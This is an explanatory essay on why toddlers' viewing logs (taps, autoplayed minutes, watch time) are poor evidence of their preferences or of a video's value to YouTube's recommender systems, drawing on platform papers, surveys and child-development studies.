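# Why toddlers' viewing behavior is a poor measure of a video's value

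## What platforms infer from viewing, and how much toddlers watch

YouTube and other video platforms use software called recommender systems to choose what to show next, based largely on which videos viewers tapped, how long they watched, and which videos they played to the end. These records are a rough but useful guide to adults' tastes. Toddlers, meaning children of 12 to 36 months, leave the same kind of records, but it is much less clear what theirs indicate. A toddler may tap a video by choice or by accident, and a video may play to the end because the child loved it or because nobody was around to stop it.

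Suppose a two-year-old is on a sofa, watching a three-minute nursery rhyme on a parent's tablet while the parent cooks. When it ends, the child does nothing, and a few seconds later another video starts, in which an adult pulls toys out of plastic eggs. This video plays for its full eleven minutes, though the child is under the table with a spoon for part of it.

YouTube records the viewing as an entry in the account's watch history. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), a paper by YouTube and Google DeepMind engineers about a system that now runs on YouTube, gives an example of the format, which includes a code for the video, the channel's name, the share of the video watched, the watch time, and the hours since the last watch. For the egg video, the share is 100% and the watch time is eleven minutes. The example has no field for who held the tablet, whether anyone picked the video, or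 where the child was looking, though YouTube may well record some of that elsewhere. YouTube's help pages define watch time as the amount of time viewers have watched a video, but a device can count only the minutes the video plays, whether or not anyone chose it or is looking.

The egg video also adds to two public counts, views and engaged views. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame (YouTube, 2026). An engaged view, the kind that counts toward a creator's eligibility to earn money, requires either a tap or playback past the first few seconds. Eleven minutes of unattended playback counts as an engaged view, and a stray tap that starts a video counts immediately. YouTube says the change did not affect recommendations.

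### Proxies and preferences

Taps, completed videos and minutes watched are all engagement signals: logged behavior that a platform treats as evidence of interest. They are mostly implicit feedback, which the platform infers from behavior. Explicit feedback is a deliberate statement, such as a rating or a survey answer. A two-year-old can produce any amount of the first kind and almost none of the second. (A like is an odd case. It is a statement when an adult presses the button, and less clearly one under a toddler's thumb.)

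A platform uses taps as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it cares about. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. According to an archived company page, YouTube learned in 2011 that a click on a video does not mean the person watched it. Ranking by clicks favored videos that people opened because of misleading titles and thumbnails and then abandoned. YouTube's engineers came to prefer watch time, which was harder to increase with a thumbnail alone.

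Inferring what someone wants from what they did is a separate step. Economists speak of revealed preference when they infer that a person who picks one option over another prefers it. This inference requires that the person can see the options, understand roughly what each will bring, and act on that understanding, including by stopping. An adult choosing from a film menu roughly meets these conditions. In the sofa example, nobody picked a video, so the inference doesn't apply unless letting a video run counts as choosing it.

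### From logs to a ranking

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016), the classic public description of YouTube's recommender, lays out two stages. A first model cuts the catalog of millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, and a second model scores and sorts them. A post about the paper on the research blog The Morning Paper (2016) quotes the engineers as saying that they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction" and work from noisy implicit feedback instead. As feedback for the first stage, a video that a user finished counted as a positive example, according to del Río's lecture slides on the paper (2016).

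The ranking stage predicted watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of a thumbnail. A standard logistic regression, trained on which impressions led to a click, estimates the odds of a click, which are clicks divided by non-clicks. The engineers weighted each click by the minutes watched afterward, which turns the odds into total minutes divided by non-clicks. Suppose YouTube shows a thumbnail 1,000 times, and 20 people tap it and watch for 5 minutes each. The score is 100/980, or about 0.10, very near the true average of 0.1 minutes per impression. If the same 20 taps lead to 15 minutes each because nobody stops the video, the score triples even though no more people chose to watch.

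This is history, and the machinery has changed a good deal since. In the system that He and colleagues describe, a version of Google's Gemini language model generates candidates directly. The engineers give every video a short code made of tokens, much as a word is made of letters, and train the model to continue a viewer's history with the code of the next video. In their scaling experiments the input covered roughly the last 100 watches. The training loss for a clicked video *v* with code tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ is

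L = − Σₜ r(user, v) · log P(sₜ | context, history, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

Minimizing L raises the probability of the videos that people clicked, and raises it more where *r*, a handcrafted reward for each click, is large. In practice, the engineers use *r* to choose which clicks enter the training data, then weight those clicks equally. The training data therefore still consists of clicks, but they are selected by a judgment of their quality.

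He et al. also use viewing logs earlier, when they train the codes. They give similar codes to videos that often appear together in viewing sequences, reasoning that people see such videos as related. If the nursery rhyme and the egg video follow each other on enough tablets, their codes become similar for every account, including those of families who never watched the pair.

Their test results show how much engagement measures can conflict. For ordinary long videos, the new model's recommendations had a click-through rate 1.42 times the older model's. Viewers watched a larger fraction of each video (1.32 times) but fewer minutes per view (0.72 times), so whether the new model did better depends on which proxy one trusts.

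In a more recent paper from YouTube, *Tokens are All You Need*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a ranking model that uses codes for the candidate video, the video now playing, and the watch history. They measure success in live tests by "Online Satisfied Engagement", a proprietary composite of prolonged watch time and positive interactions such as likes and saves. Likes and saves add information for adults, but toddlers seldom press either button on purpose, so for a toddler's session the composite is probably close to plain watch time.

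YouTube says its recommendations rely on more than watch time. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauges from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In a September 2026 interview that PPC Land reported, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said that no single metric is a good indicator of value. For example, a viewer may keep watching for a payoff that never comes, which adds watch time but leaves the viewer unsatisfied. He said surveys help to identify such cases, and that the weight of each signal varies between people, devices and moments.

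Little of this correction works for toddlers. YouTube's help page about recommendations lists its primary signals as watch history, search history, channel subscriptions, likes, dislikes, the "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" options, and satisfaction surveys. Most of these require reading, typing or forming an opinion about a channel, so a two-year-old on her own provides only watch history and perhaps an accidental like. According to the same page, the video now playing is the main signal for what comes next, and watch history is the main signal for the homepage. A toddler produces both without doing anything deliberate.

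### How many toddlers watch

The best recent figures for the United States come from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,054 parents of children aged 12 and under, conducted from 13 to 26 May 2025 (*How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*). *How parents describe their kids' tech use* gives the detailed results. Pew's age groups do not match the definition of a toddler, because "under 2" includes infants (children under 12 months) and "2 to 4" includes preschoolers.

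| Child's age | Ever watches YouTube | Watches daily | Watched daily in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 62% | 35% | 24% |
| 2 to 4 | 84% | 51% | 38% |

In 2020, 45% of children under two watched at all, and most of the growth in overall use has come from the youngest children. The share of children aged 5 to 12 who watch daily has held steady and is now 54%. Children aged 2 to 4 are nearly as likely to watch daily.

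Among parents whose child watches YouTube, 95% of those with a child under two and 93% of those with a child aged 2 to 4 say they ever watch along. Because "ever" includes parents who do so only occasionally, many sessions could still take place without a parent watching.

*YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* (Woods, McClure and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a narrower age range. The study recruited 361 families in a midwestern US state with children aged 24 to 26 months. Of these children, 71.5% watched YouTube or YouTube Kids, the company's separate children's app, at least occasionally. Among all the children, 48.5% regularly watched the main site, 5.5% regularly used only YouTube Kids, and 6.9% regularly used both. The sample was largely white and all from one region, so the exact shares may differ elsewhere. The preference for the main site matters here because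 the engineering papers describe that site.

Woods and colleagues also had to work out whose viewing a history recorded. They asked the families of regular viewers for the last ten videos the child had seen. Some children watched under a parent's account, so an examiner had to make sure the parent's own viewing wasn't included. Others watched without an account or with history turned off. The researchers could separate the child's viewing from the parent's because the parent was in the room. This is harder for a recommender that has only the account's history, where a toddler's egg videos and an adult's cooking videos appear in one sequence.

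### Three things the signal might stand for

Whether toddlers' viewing is a good measure depends on which of at least three things it is supposed to measure. The first is the child's own preference, meaning what she would choose and keep watching if she had real options and some understanding of them. The second is parental intent, or what the parent wanted from the viewing, such as learning, calm or twenty free minutes. The third is content value, or how much a video benefits the child through learning, comfort or enjoyment, minus any harm.

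An adult viewer is usually the person who wants the video, decides to watch it and experiences the result. YouTube can therefore describe its core job as a single task, finding videos that people "want to watch and that will give them value". With a toddler, the child wants the video, the parent decides whether to hand over the tablet, and the benefit or harm may appear only later.

Watch time can be a fair proxy for one kind of value while it fails for another. Pew asked parents why they let a child use a smartphone. Among parents of a smartphone user under 5, 65% said it was to calm the child down, compared with 34% for children aged 5 to 12. For a parent who wants quiet in a waiting room, any video that holds the child's attention for twenty minutes works, so minutes watched is a decent measure of success, whatever the video taught. At bedtime, the same parent might want the child to stop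 watching the same video after a few minutes, yet the log entries for the two viewings could be identical.

Judging a video's value requires evidence from outside the viewing log. In a study by Woods and colleagues, trained coders watched each video for at least ten minutes, or to the end if it was shorter, and scored features such as educational content and role modeling. This method is slow and involves judgment, but it does not assume that a video is good because a child sat in front of it. Enjoyment is still part of the benefit, so a video that a toddler loves has some value even if it teaches nothing.

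### The view that the feed mirrors children's wishes

There is a reasonable case that people worry too much about toddlers' viewing signals. Adrienne LaFrance made it in *The Algorithm That Makes Preschoolers Obsessed With YouTube* (The Atlantic, 2017). She wrote that children on the YouTube Kids app select the programming themselves, down to the second they lose interest and tap on something else, which makes the app "a giant reflection of what kids want". Broadcast television never gave small children that much choice. On this view, adults who dislike surprise-egg videos are mostly reacting to a difference between children's taste and their own.

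The developmental psychologists in the article give the view some support. Georgene Troseth of Vanderbilt University notes that many toddlers develop "extremely intense interests" at around 18 months, so a feed full of trains may match a child's actual interests. Sandra Calvert of Georgetown University attributes part of the repetition to children trying to understand the story. Heather Kirkorian's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Madison found that young children, some of them under 2, learned differently when they could interact with an app than when they only watched. She suggests that children who can choose are likely to pick material that meets their learning goals. If she is right, preference would also be some guide to content's value.

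The industry says it gives viewers what they want. YouTube tells creators that "the algorithm follows the audience". Beaupré says the recommender offers longer videos because people who watch on televisions want them. The founder of ChuChu TV, a nursery-rhyme channel based in India, says, "We know what our subscribers want, and we give it to them" (reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Raised by YouTube*, 2018). But a subscriber is an account, and an adult normally sets it up.

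LaFrance's own reporting complicates the idea that the feed mirrors children's preferences. Video makers copy whatever is popular, children click on the copies, and the recommender offers more of them, so the feed reflects children's choices among videos it has already offered. "Honestly, YouTube picks for you," one maker of toy videos told her. She also writes about toddlers and preschoolers together, while Kirkorian warns in the same article that a two-year-old and a four-year-old take very different things from the same video. A four-year-old who flicks through thumbnails looking for a favorite character is partway to choosing competently. Kirkorian's experiments compared interacting with watching, which is different from choosing from a feed, and she calls her explanation of why choice helps speculative.

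When a toddler taps a video on purpose and leaves it when bored, her behavior is still evidence of what she likes. It is less direct evidence of her parents' intent or the video's value. This evidence comes only from the part of the log that she produced by choosing, which includes none of the eleven minutes on the sofa.

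## How autoplay and stray taps are recorded as choices

Autoplay, the feature that starts a new video when the last one ends, heavily affects how much of a toddler's viewing log comes from choosing. Google's help page *Autoplay videos* describes how YouTube's player shows the next video when one ends, and how a viewer can stop it from starting by tapping Cancel, scrolling past the player or typing. Otherwise it starts after about eight seconds, according to *Does autoplay distort what we watch online?* (2023), an article from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. The new video's watch time then starts to add up.

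The next video therefore plays unless the viewer takes a quick and specific action to stop it. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) describes the end of a video as a natural stopping point, which prompts viewers to decide whether to continue. Autoplay makes this decision easy to miss, and the platform then responds as if the viewer had signaled interest. That study concerned teenagers, who, unlike toddlers, can read the word "Cancel".

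A two-year-old might start an hour of viewing by tapping a five-minute nursery rhyme, and the other 55 minutes would come from autoplay.

| Minutes | Video | What started it | What the child does | Share played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Nursery rhyme | Her tap | Watches | 100% |
| 5–16 | Toys in plastic eggs | Autoplay | Watches | 100% |
| 16–28 | Trucks | Autoplay | Watches for 4 minutes, then goes under the table | 100% |
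| 28–43 | Animal songs | Autoplay | Comes back and watches | 100% |
| 43–60 | Bath toys | Autoplay | Watches for 2 minutes, then falls asleep | 100% |

The log for this session records 60 minutes of watch time and five videos played to the end. The child's one tap accounts for five of those minutes, or 8%. For another 23 minutes, she was under the table or asleep. She watched the remaining 32 minutes without having chosen them, which makes them harder to interpret. She stayed when she could have wandered off, so the videos at least held her attention, but she didn't pick any of them over something else.

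The easiest way for a toddler to reject a video is to walk away, which the log doesn't record. In 2016, YouTube's engineers used finished videos as positive examples. If those included autoplayed videos, a toddler who tapped one video and walked away while it and four more played to the end would have given them five positive examples.

### How much viewing autoplay adds

The closest experiment to this situation is *Coco's Videos*, which Alexis Hiniker, Sharon Heung and colleagues at the University of Washington presented at a computing conference in 2018. It tested preschoolers, not toddlers. According to *Can giving children more control reduce screen-time battles?*, a summary on MeeVee's company blog, 24 families with children aged three to five used the researchers' video app at home for three weeks. Before watching, each child planned how long to watch and what to do afterward, such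 as reading a book or playing outside.

The families rotated through three versions of the app, which differed in what happened after the planned videos ended. The neutral version reminded the child of the plan and let her stop or build a new playlist. The second version locked her out for a while. (According to MeeVee, the lock lasted three minutes, while the University of Washington Information School's *Apps for children should emphasize parent and child choice, researchers say* describes it as a limit of one video per session.) The third version automatically played related videos.

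With the neutral version, many children stopped watching by themselves, Hiniker reports in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation*. When the playlist ended as planned, children regularly put the tablet away even though they knew they could watch more, and they often announced that they were done and what they would do next. When new videos started automatically, the same children kept watching, talked less about their next activity, and more often needed a parent to step in.

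In BOLD's *Should screens tell kids to end screen-time?*, Hiniker writes that children in the neutral and locked versions were equally likely to turn off the screen themselves, and equally likely to fight with their parents about watching more. Autoplay made both outcomes worse. Hiniker told the University of Washington Information School that parents' frustration with autoplay "came up a lot".

For a recommender, the important comparison is between the neutral and autoplay versions, which gave children the same videos and options. The extra minutes came from the design of the player, but in a viewing log they would look like stronger interest in the videos. With 24 families, the study is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size. The study also gives some support to the more hopeful view, because a preschooler who has made a plan and reaches a clear ending can often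 decide to stop, and that decision is informative.

The data on autoplay are better for adults. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) recruited 76 adults in the United States who used Netflix at least three times a week. They randomly assigned half to switch autoplay off and half to leave it on for 10 to 17 days, and a browser extension checked that people kept to their setting. Afterward, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and shared them with the researchers, who used six months of viewing from before the experiment as a baseline.

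Switching autoplay off shortened the average session by 17.6 minutes, or about 31% of the 55.9-minute baseline. Both groups watched more each day during the study than before it, probably because they knew that researchers were interested in their viewing, but daily viewing rose by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay than in the comparison group. The session result is easier to interpret because session length in the comparison group hardly changed.

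Before the experiment, 95% of these adults agreed that they were in control of how long they spent on Netflix. All of them had autoplay on, yet 62% disagreed that they liked to let content play automatically. Turning autoplay off lengthened the gap between episodes by only about 24 seconds, so a short pause and one press of a button were enough to end many sessions earlier.

But people welcomed some of the extra viewing. According to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay*, about half of the people who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant liked not having to leave a comfortable bed. Others said they fell asleep to Netflix, crocheted with it on in the background, or played a show for their dog. Adults' logs also contain many unattended minutes, but in most of these cases an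 adult had decided to let the video run.

In a trial, the regulator Ofcom showed 2,800 adults six clips on a mock video platform and put a warning in front of the potentially harmful ones. Just under 25% skipped when they had to click either to play or to skip, 16% when the clip would play after five seconds of inaction, and 48% when it would skip itself after five seconds. The share who started watching therefore ranged from 52% to 84%, though the clips and the basic warning were the same.

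Under autoplay, about 42 of every 100 clips with warnings started because someone clicked, and about 42 more started because the countdown ran out. A log that recorded only starts would not distinguish between the two groups.

Still, adults resisted autoplay more than they resisted autoskip. Ofcom suggests that a warning followed by automatic playback struck people as odd and made them pay attention. Consistent with this, 61% of those who saw the autoplay version accurately recalled the warning, compared with 39% of those who saw the autoskip version. The participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual.

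### Why toddlers rarely override it

To refuse the next video, a viewer has to know that it is coming, prefer to do something else, and find the right button within a few seconds. Toddlers struggle with all three. In *Touchscreen Prompts for Preschoolers*, Hiniker, Sobel and colleagues (2015) tested 34 children aged two to five on the prompts apps usually use to show children what to do. Children under three could follow instructions only when an adult demonstrated the gesture in person. By about three and a half, children could follow the app's spoken instructions and on-screen demonstrations. A two-year-old is therefore unlikely to understand a countdown and a Cancel button.

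Stopping also takes self-control. A speaker in Children and Screens' *Meltdowns to Mindfulness*, a discussion of self-regulation in early childhood, describes this as the ability to stop and think before acting. The speaker adds that adults don't expect it of three-year-olds. The children who put the tablet away in *Coco's Videos* were at least three, and an app helped them by reminding them of their own plan.

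Toddlers can respond to an ending, though. For *Supporting Intentional Media Use in Families*, Hiniker (2017) interviewed parents and collected diaries about how toddlers and preschoolers start and stop watching. Young children found it easier to move on when the technology prompted them to than when only a parent did. If that is right, the silence at the end of a nursery rhyme could be useful both to a toddler and to anyone trying to learn whether she wants more, but autoplay ends it after about eight seconds.

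An adult who lets the next episode start has usually passed up a chance to stop it, which is weak evidence that the adult wanted it. The same inaction from a two-year-old may not be evidence of this, because the child may not know that the episode could be stopped.

### Where autoplay is on

YouTube has for years set its defaults as if autoplay suits children poorly. Tubefilter (August 2021) reported that the company was adding an autoplay option to YouTube Kids, off by default, and would later let parents lock it. YouTube says in *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026) that autoplay is not on by default for users under 18. For adults, by contrast, Holt (2026) describes autoplay in *Where to find YouTube's autoplay settings and how to turn it off* as "typically on by default", and a Google help page gives the same default for users aged 18 or over.

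| Where the toddler watches | Autoplay by default | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| A parent's own YouTube account | On | The switch in the player or settings |
| A supervised child account on YouTube | Off | The same switch, unless a parent has disabled autoplay |
| YouTube Kids | Off | The child or the parent, unless a parent has disabled autoplay |

YouTube's guide for parents, *Exploration starts here*, gives the setting for supervised accounts. YouTube presents those accounts as a step for older children and YouTube Kids as the product for ages 0 to 12, so a toddler who uses YouTube Kids as intended starts with autoplay off, but many toddlers watch elsewhere. The two-year-olds in the study by Woods and colleagues were far more likely to use the main site regularly than YouTube Kids, and some watched on a parent's account, where the adult default applies.

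Even in YouTube Kids, a child can easily change the default and turn autoplay on. According to Google's overview of the app's settings, this takes two taps on a phone, one on a menu and one on the autoplay button, or one click on a computer. Autoplay then stays on until someone turns it off. By contrast, a parent must solve a multiplication problem or enter a passcode to open the app's parental settings, according to Google's *Manage YouTube Kids profile settings*. A two-year-old could therefore turn on autoplay without knowing it, unless a parent has already disabled the feature.

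YouTube also acknowledges that videos sometimes play when nobody is watching. Its main remedy is to pause the video and show the message "Continue watching?" According to a Google help page, the message is meant to "protect your watch history" and save data when the user isn't watching. With autoplay on, it appears before 30 minutes of uninterrupted watching on a mobile device, 60 minutes on the web, or 180 minutes on a television. Autoplay itself stops after 30 minutes without activity on a mobile network, or after four hours on Wi-Fi.

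With these limits, if the tablet counts as a mobile device and the message appears at minute 30, the log would contain 30 minutes of the hour on the sofa instead of 60, and none of the time when the child was asleep. But 25 of those 30 minutes would still come from autoplay, including eight when she was under the table. On a television, the whole hour would pass without a message. A toddler who pats the screen may also reset the timer or tap "Yes".

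YouTube's help pages describe a way to pause unattended playback, but they don't mention giving less weight to the minutes that autoplayed before the pause. YouTube may do this internally, since it varies how much each signal counts. Outsiders can't tell whether an autoplayed minute counts for less than a chosen one.

A new California law could change the defaults. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed limits on personalized feeds and autoplay for users under 16. Euronews' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California to block kids social media law* (2026) reported the three companies' challenge in November. They argue that the law overrides editorial discretion and parental choice, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Rijo's *Google sues to block California's under-16 feed ban on YouTube* (2026) reports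 that fines of up to $50,000 per affected minor are due to start on 1 January 2027.

According to Rijo's article, Google's position is that picking YouTube's next video is publishing. If so, YouTube chooses the next video, and it is awkward to count the minutes that follow as the viewer's choice. Either way, the law may do little for a two-year-old watching on her mother's account, where YouTube has an adult's age on file.

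### What a toddler's tap means

A tap seems like better evidence of a choice than a minute of autoplay, because somebody has to touch the screen. YouTube immediately counts a tap that starts a video as an engaged view, and it bases the vast majority of its creator analytics on engaged views.

Children learn to use a touchscreen early. Hourcade, Mascher and colleagues (2015), in *Look, My Baby Is Using an iPad!*, analyzed more than 200 YouTube videos of infants and toddlers with tablets. Just over half of the children aged 12 to 17 months used the tablet with at least moderate ability, and about 90% did by the age of two. Parents decide which clips to post, so this sample probably makes toddlers look more skilled than they are.

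*Touch-Screen Technology Usage in Toddlers* (Ahearne, Dilworth and colleagues, 2016) draws on parent questionnaires about 82 children aged 12 to 36 months and suggests a slightly later start. Parents reported a median age of 24 months for swiping, unlocking a device and actively looking for touchscreen features, and 25 months for identifying and using specific features. Only about a third of the children could do all four. Although these are parents' reports, they suggest that toddlers differ a good deal in how purposefully they use a screen.

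In *Toddlers Using Tablets*, Courage, Frizzell and colleagues (2021) gave 31 two-year-olds, on average nearly 31 months old, a shape-matching app and a storybook app, and compared them with 29 three-year-olds. The two-year-olds could make simple touches to reach a goal, and they made fewer errors with practice, though the three-year-olds did better on every measure. This is fairly strong evidence that many older toddlers tap on purpose, but an adult was present to help, and the apps gave them clear goals that a page of thumbnails doesn't.

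Toddlers' tapping accuracy is less well documented, because many of the detailed measurements start at age three. Vatavu, Cramariuc and Schipor (2015), in *Touch Interaction for Children Aged 3 to 6 Years*, found that children's taps became faster and more accurate over those years. Young children also touch the screen by accident. In a 2012 guide for app designers, Sesame Workshop, the organization behind *Sesame Street*, advised against putting buttons along the bottom edge, where preschoolers tend to rest their wrists. Toddlers probably have at least as much trouble.

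A missed tap in a drawing app may leave a stray mark, but on a page of thumbnails, where there is little empty space, it may well start another video. A lingering touch or pointer can count too. On a computer, resting the pointer on a thumbnail starts a preview, which YouTube counts as a view and soon as an engaged view. According to Google's *Get started creating YouTube Shorts*, every start or replay of a Short, YouTube's short vertical video format, has added a view since 31 March 2025, with no minimum watch time. A 30-second Short that repeats for ten minutes in front of a distracted toddler would add 20 views.

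Even a deliberate tap isn't always a choice of video. Toddlers enjoy making things happen, and a screen that changes picture and sound at every touch lets them do this easily. A child who taps six thumbnails in a minute may enjoy the tapping and have no opinion about the videos. In the log, this might look like a viewer who rejected five videos and settled on the sixth.

Stray taps can start a video or end one that the child was enjoying, so they can add or remove minutes of viewing, while autoplay nearly always adds them. Random errors tend to average out over many viewers, but errors in one direction, such as those from autoplay, don't.

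### Choosing between options

Even when a toddler's touch is accurate and deliberate, her choice between two options may reveal little about which one she prefers. In *Cake or Broccoli?*, Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019) asked 24 one- and two-year-olds either-or questions, such as whether a bear lived in an igloo or a tepee. When the children answered aloud, they gave the last-named option about 85% of the time. Recordings of everyday conversations showed the same tendency in two-year-olds, but it had largely faded by age four. The researchers think it occurs because the last words are the easiest to remember and repeat.

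Part of the experiment suggests that this result does not apply to video thumbnails. When children answered by pointing at pictures, they picked the second option only about half the time. Tapping a thumbnail is much more like pointing than speaking, and the pictures stay in view, so the child doesn't have to remember the options. The bias is more likely to affect the log when a parent offers a spoken choice and enters the child's answer. A father asks, "Ducks or trucks?", the child says "trucks", and he types it into the search box. The platform records a search, which is one of the most deliberate signals it has, but the child may have said "trucks" only because the father said it last.

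For a choice to reveal a preference, it should also be reasonably stable. Economists test this by checking whether a person's choices contradict each other. For example, someone who picks apples over pears when they can afford either shouldn't later pick pears when they can still afford apples. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) ran such a test with bags of chips and boxes of juice in *GARP for Kids*. The seven-year-olds contradicted themselves less often than if they had chosen at random, but more often than the 11-year-olds, who were about as consistent as university students. The test is too complicated for two-year-olds, so it can't show how consistent toddlers are, but the results suggest that consistency is still developing well after the toddler years.

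*When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (Silver, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which children aged 10 to 20 months chose between two toys that were about equally attractive. The experimenters then offered each child the rejected toy and a new one. The children tended to avoid the toy they had rejected, but this effect disappeared when an experimenter made the first choice for them.

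If the same thing happens with videos, a nearly arbitrary first tap could help create a preference that guides later taps. Those later taps would be real choices, and a recommender that followed them would give the child something she liked. But the log would make her initial preference for the first video look stronger than it was, and a different layout on the first day might have led to a different favorite. The experiment used toys that a child could see and reach, so applying its result to a feed is a guess.

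### Favorite videos

Some toddlers know what they want to watch. Many parents of two-year-olds have heard their child demand the same song several times in a row and cry if another comes on. DeLoache, Simcock and Macari (2007), in *Planes, Trains, Automobiles—and Tea Sets*, interviewed parents and found that almost a third of young children had the kind of extremely intense interest that Troseth described. A child with such an interest in trains can recognize a train in a thumbnail without reading.

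Even a very clumsy child can show such a preference through taps. Suppose a screen shows four videos, and half of her taps are deliberate and go to the train video while the other half land at random. The train video then gets 62.5% of her taps (half, plus a quarter of the remaining half), while each of the others gets 12.5%. An hour of autoplay gives no such ranking, because all five videos in the example played to 100%.

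Repeated taps on the same video are stronger evidence that a child chose it. If the screen shows eight videos in a new order each day, the chance of accidentally hitting a video specified in advance five days in a row is (1/8)⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. A child who does this is almost certainly looking for the video. But real feeds tend to bring back what an account has watched before, often prominently. If stray taps land on the largest thumbnail 60% of the time, and the same video is there every day, the chance of five accidental hits in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The platform has a record of where each thumbnail was and could correct for this, but only if it treats the child's taps as possible accidents.

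Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 adult YouTube users in the United States for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* and found that autoplay and recommendations mostly undermined their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. A toddler can also seek out a particular video, by asking for "the digger song" until somebody searches for it or by scrolling past other videos to reach it. These actions take effort and require her to know what she is looking for, so they are good evidence of what she wants. But a parent often does the searching, and the search looks the same whether the child begged for the song or the parent thought of it.

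## What holds a toddler's gaze, and whether the child learns from it

A viewing log can't show when a toddler is looking at the screen, but developmental psychologists can measure this. They film the child's face or use an eye tracker while a video plays, and time every look. This gives them something like watch time, minus the time when the child isn't looking. Their results suggest how much a platform could learn about a video from toddlers if its logs were far better.

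### Salience and information value

Shepherd's 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, *Learning with Limited Attention*, distinguishes two things that draw a child's eyes. Salience is the power of motion, contrast, color, cuts and sound to attract attention regardless of meaning. Information value is how much the child can learn by looking. Infants and young children tend to attend most to moderately surprising events, probably because these offer the most to learn. Researchers have to control for contrast, color and motion to show this preference. Everyday videos have no such controls, and a producer can add quick cuts and bright colors to a video about anything.

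*Video Comprehensibility and Attention in Very Young Children* (Pempek, Kirkorian and colleagues, 2010) describes a disagreement among psychologists about what keeps children watching. One account is that cuts, zooms and sound effects repeatedly trigger the orienting reflex, an automatic turn toward anything new. Another is that watching television is a learned skill, and children look in order to follow what is happening. A third account, from 1983, combines the two by proposing that eye-catching features dominate at first and that children gain control of their attention as they grow and watch more. In a broader theory of early attention, a system that turns toward novelty develops at roughly 3 to 9 months, and a second system, which helps children shift their attention deliberately, starts to matter at around 18 months.

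Salience still has some influence on where toddlers look. Hunter, Wong and Oakes (2026), in *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, showed photographs of places such as kitchens and landscapes to 107 infants aged 5 to 12 months and 79 toddlers aged 13 to 21 months. The infants looked longer at scenes with more edges, meaning abrupt changes in brightness. The number of edges did not affect how long the toddlers looked, but they looked longest at scenes with a moderate proportion of horizontal and vertical edges. Hunter and colleagues also cite evidence that basic visual features have more influence on where 24-month-olds look than on where adults look. The influences that compete with salience also change with age. At 18 months, toddlers' attention to a scene depended most on faces, and at 30 months on things that other people in the scene were looking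 at or touching. A photograph has no motion or cuts, so salience probably matters more in a video.

### When the story starts to matter

To find out whether children are following a video or only reacting to it, researchers compare a normal video with one that is attention-grabbing but has little or no meaning. Richards and Cronise (2000) did this in *Extended Visual Fixation in the Early Preschool Years* with 40 children, ten each at 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, who sat on a parent's lap in front of a television. In one session they saw a *Sesame Street* movie. About a week later they saw moving computer-generated patterns with random sounds, mixed with clips from the movie. At 6 months, the average look lasted 11 seconds in the movie session and 8 seconds in the mixed one. At 24 months, the averages were 25 and 12 seconds.

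Later papers often oversimplify this a little by saying that only children of 18 months and over looked reliably longer at *Sesame Street* than at the patterns. The two sessions already differed somewhat at 12 months on one of the two statistical measures of look length. In the mixed session, children of all ages taken together looked at the movie clips 85% of the time and at the patterns 66%. The clearest change with age was that long looks at the movie became more common.

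These children looked at meaningless patterns 66% of the time, which is striking for anyone who ranks videos. However, they had little else to look at.

The patterns also had no faces or characters, so the older children may simply have recognized the puppets. Pempek and colleagues avoided this problem by using *Teletubbies*, a program for infants and toddlers. In ten-minute segments, they either shuffled the shots, each about five seconds long, or reversed every line of speech. Both changes destroyed the segment's comprehensibility, or how well a viewer of a given age can follow it, but kept the characters, colors and pace. The study included 103 children, who sat on a parent's lap with toys within reach. The main results come from the first ten minutes, when about half the children saw a normal segment and the others saw a distorted one.

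| Age | Average look, normal | Average look, distorted | Share of time looking, normal | Share of time looking, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.2 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 58% | 56% |
| 12 months | 8.2 seconds | 8.0 seconds | 48% | 50% |
| 18 months | 14.6 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 64% | 65% |
| 24 months | 23.1 seconds | 9.5 seconds | 79% | 64% |

At 6 and 12 months, the nonsense version held children's attention as well as the normal one. At 18 and 24 months, children looked at the normal version for much longer at a time, which suggests that they were starting to follow it. This is good evidence that toddlers' attention reflects something about a video beyond its brightness and noise.

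But that information was in the length of each look, and the distortions had no reliable effect on total looking time. In ten minutes, the 18-month-olds looked at the normal version for about 6.4 minutes and the distorted one for about 6.5. A platform that measured looking time would have rated the two versions as equal, and one that measured playback time would have recorded ten minutes for each.

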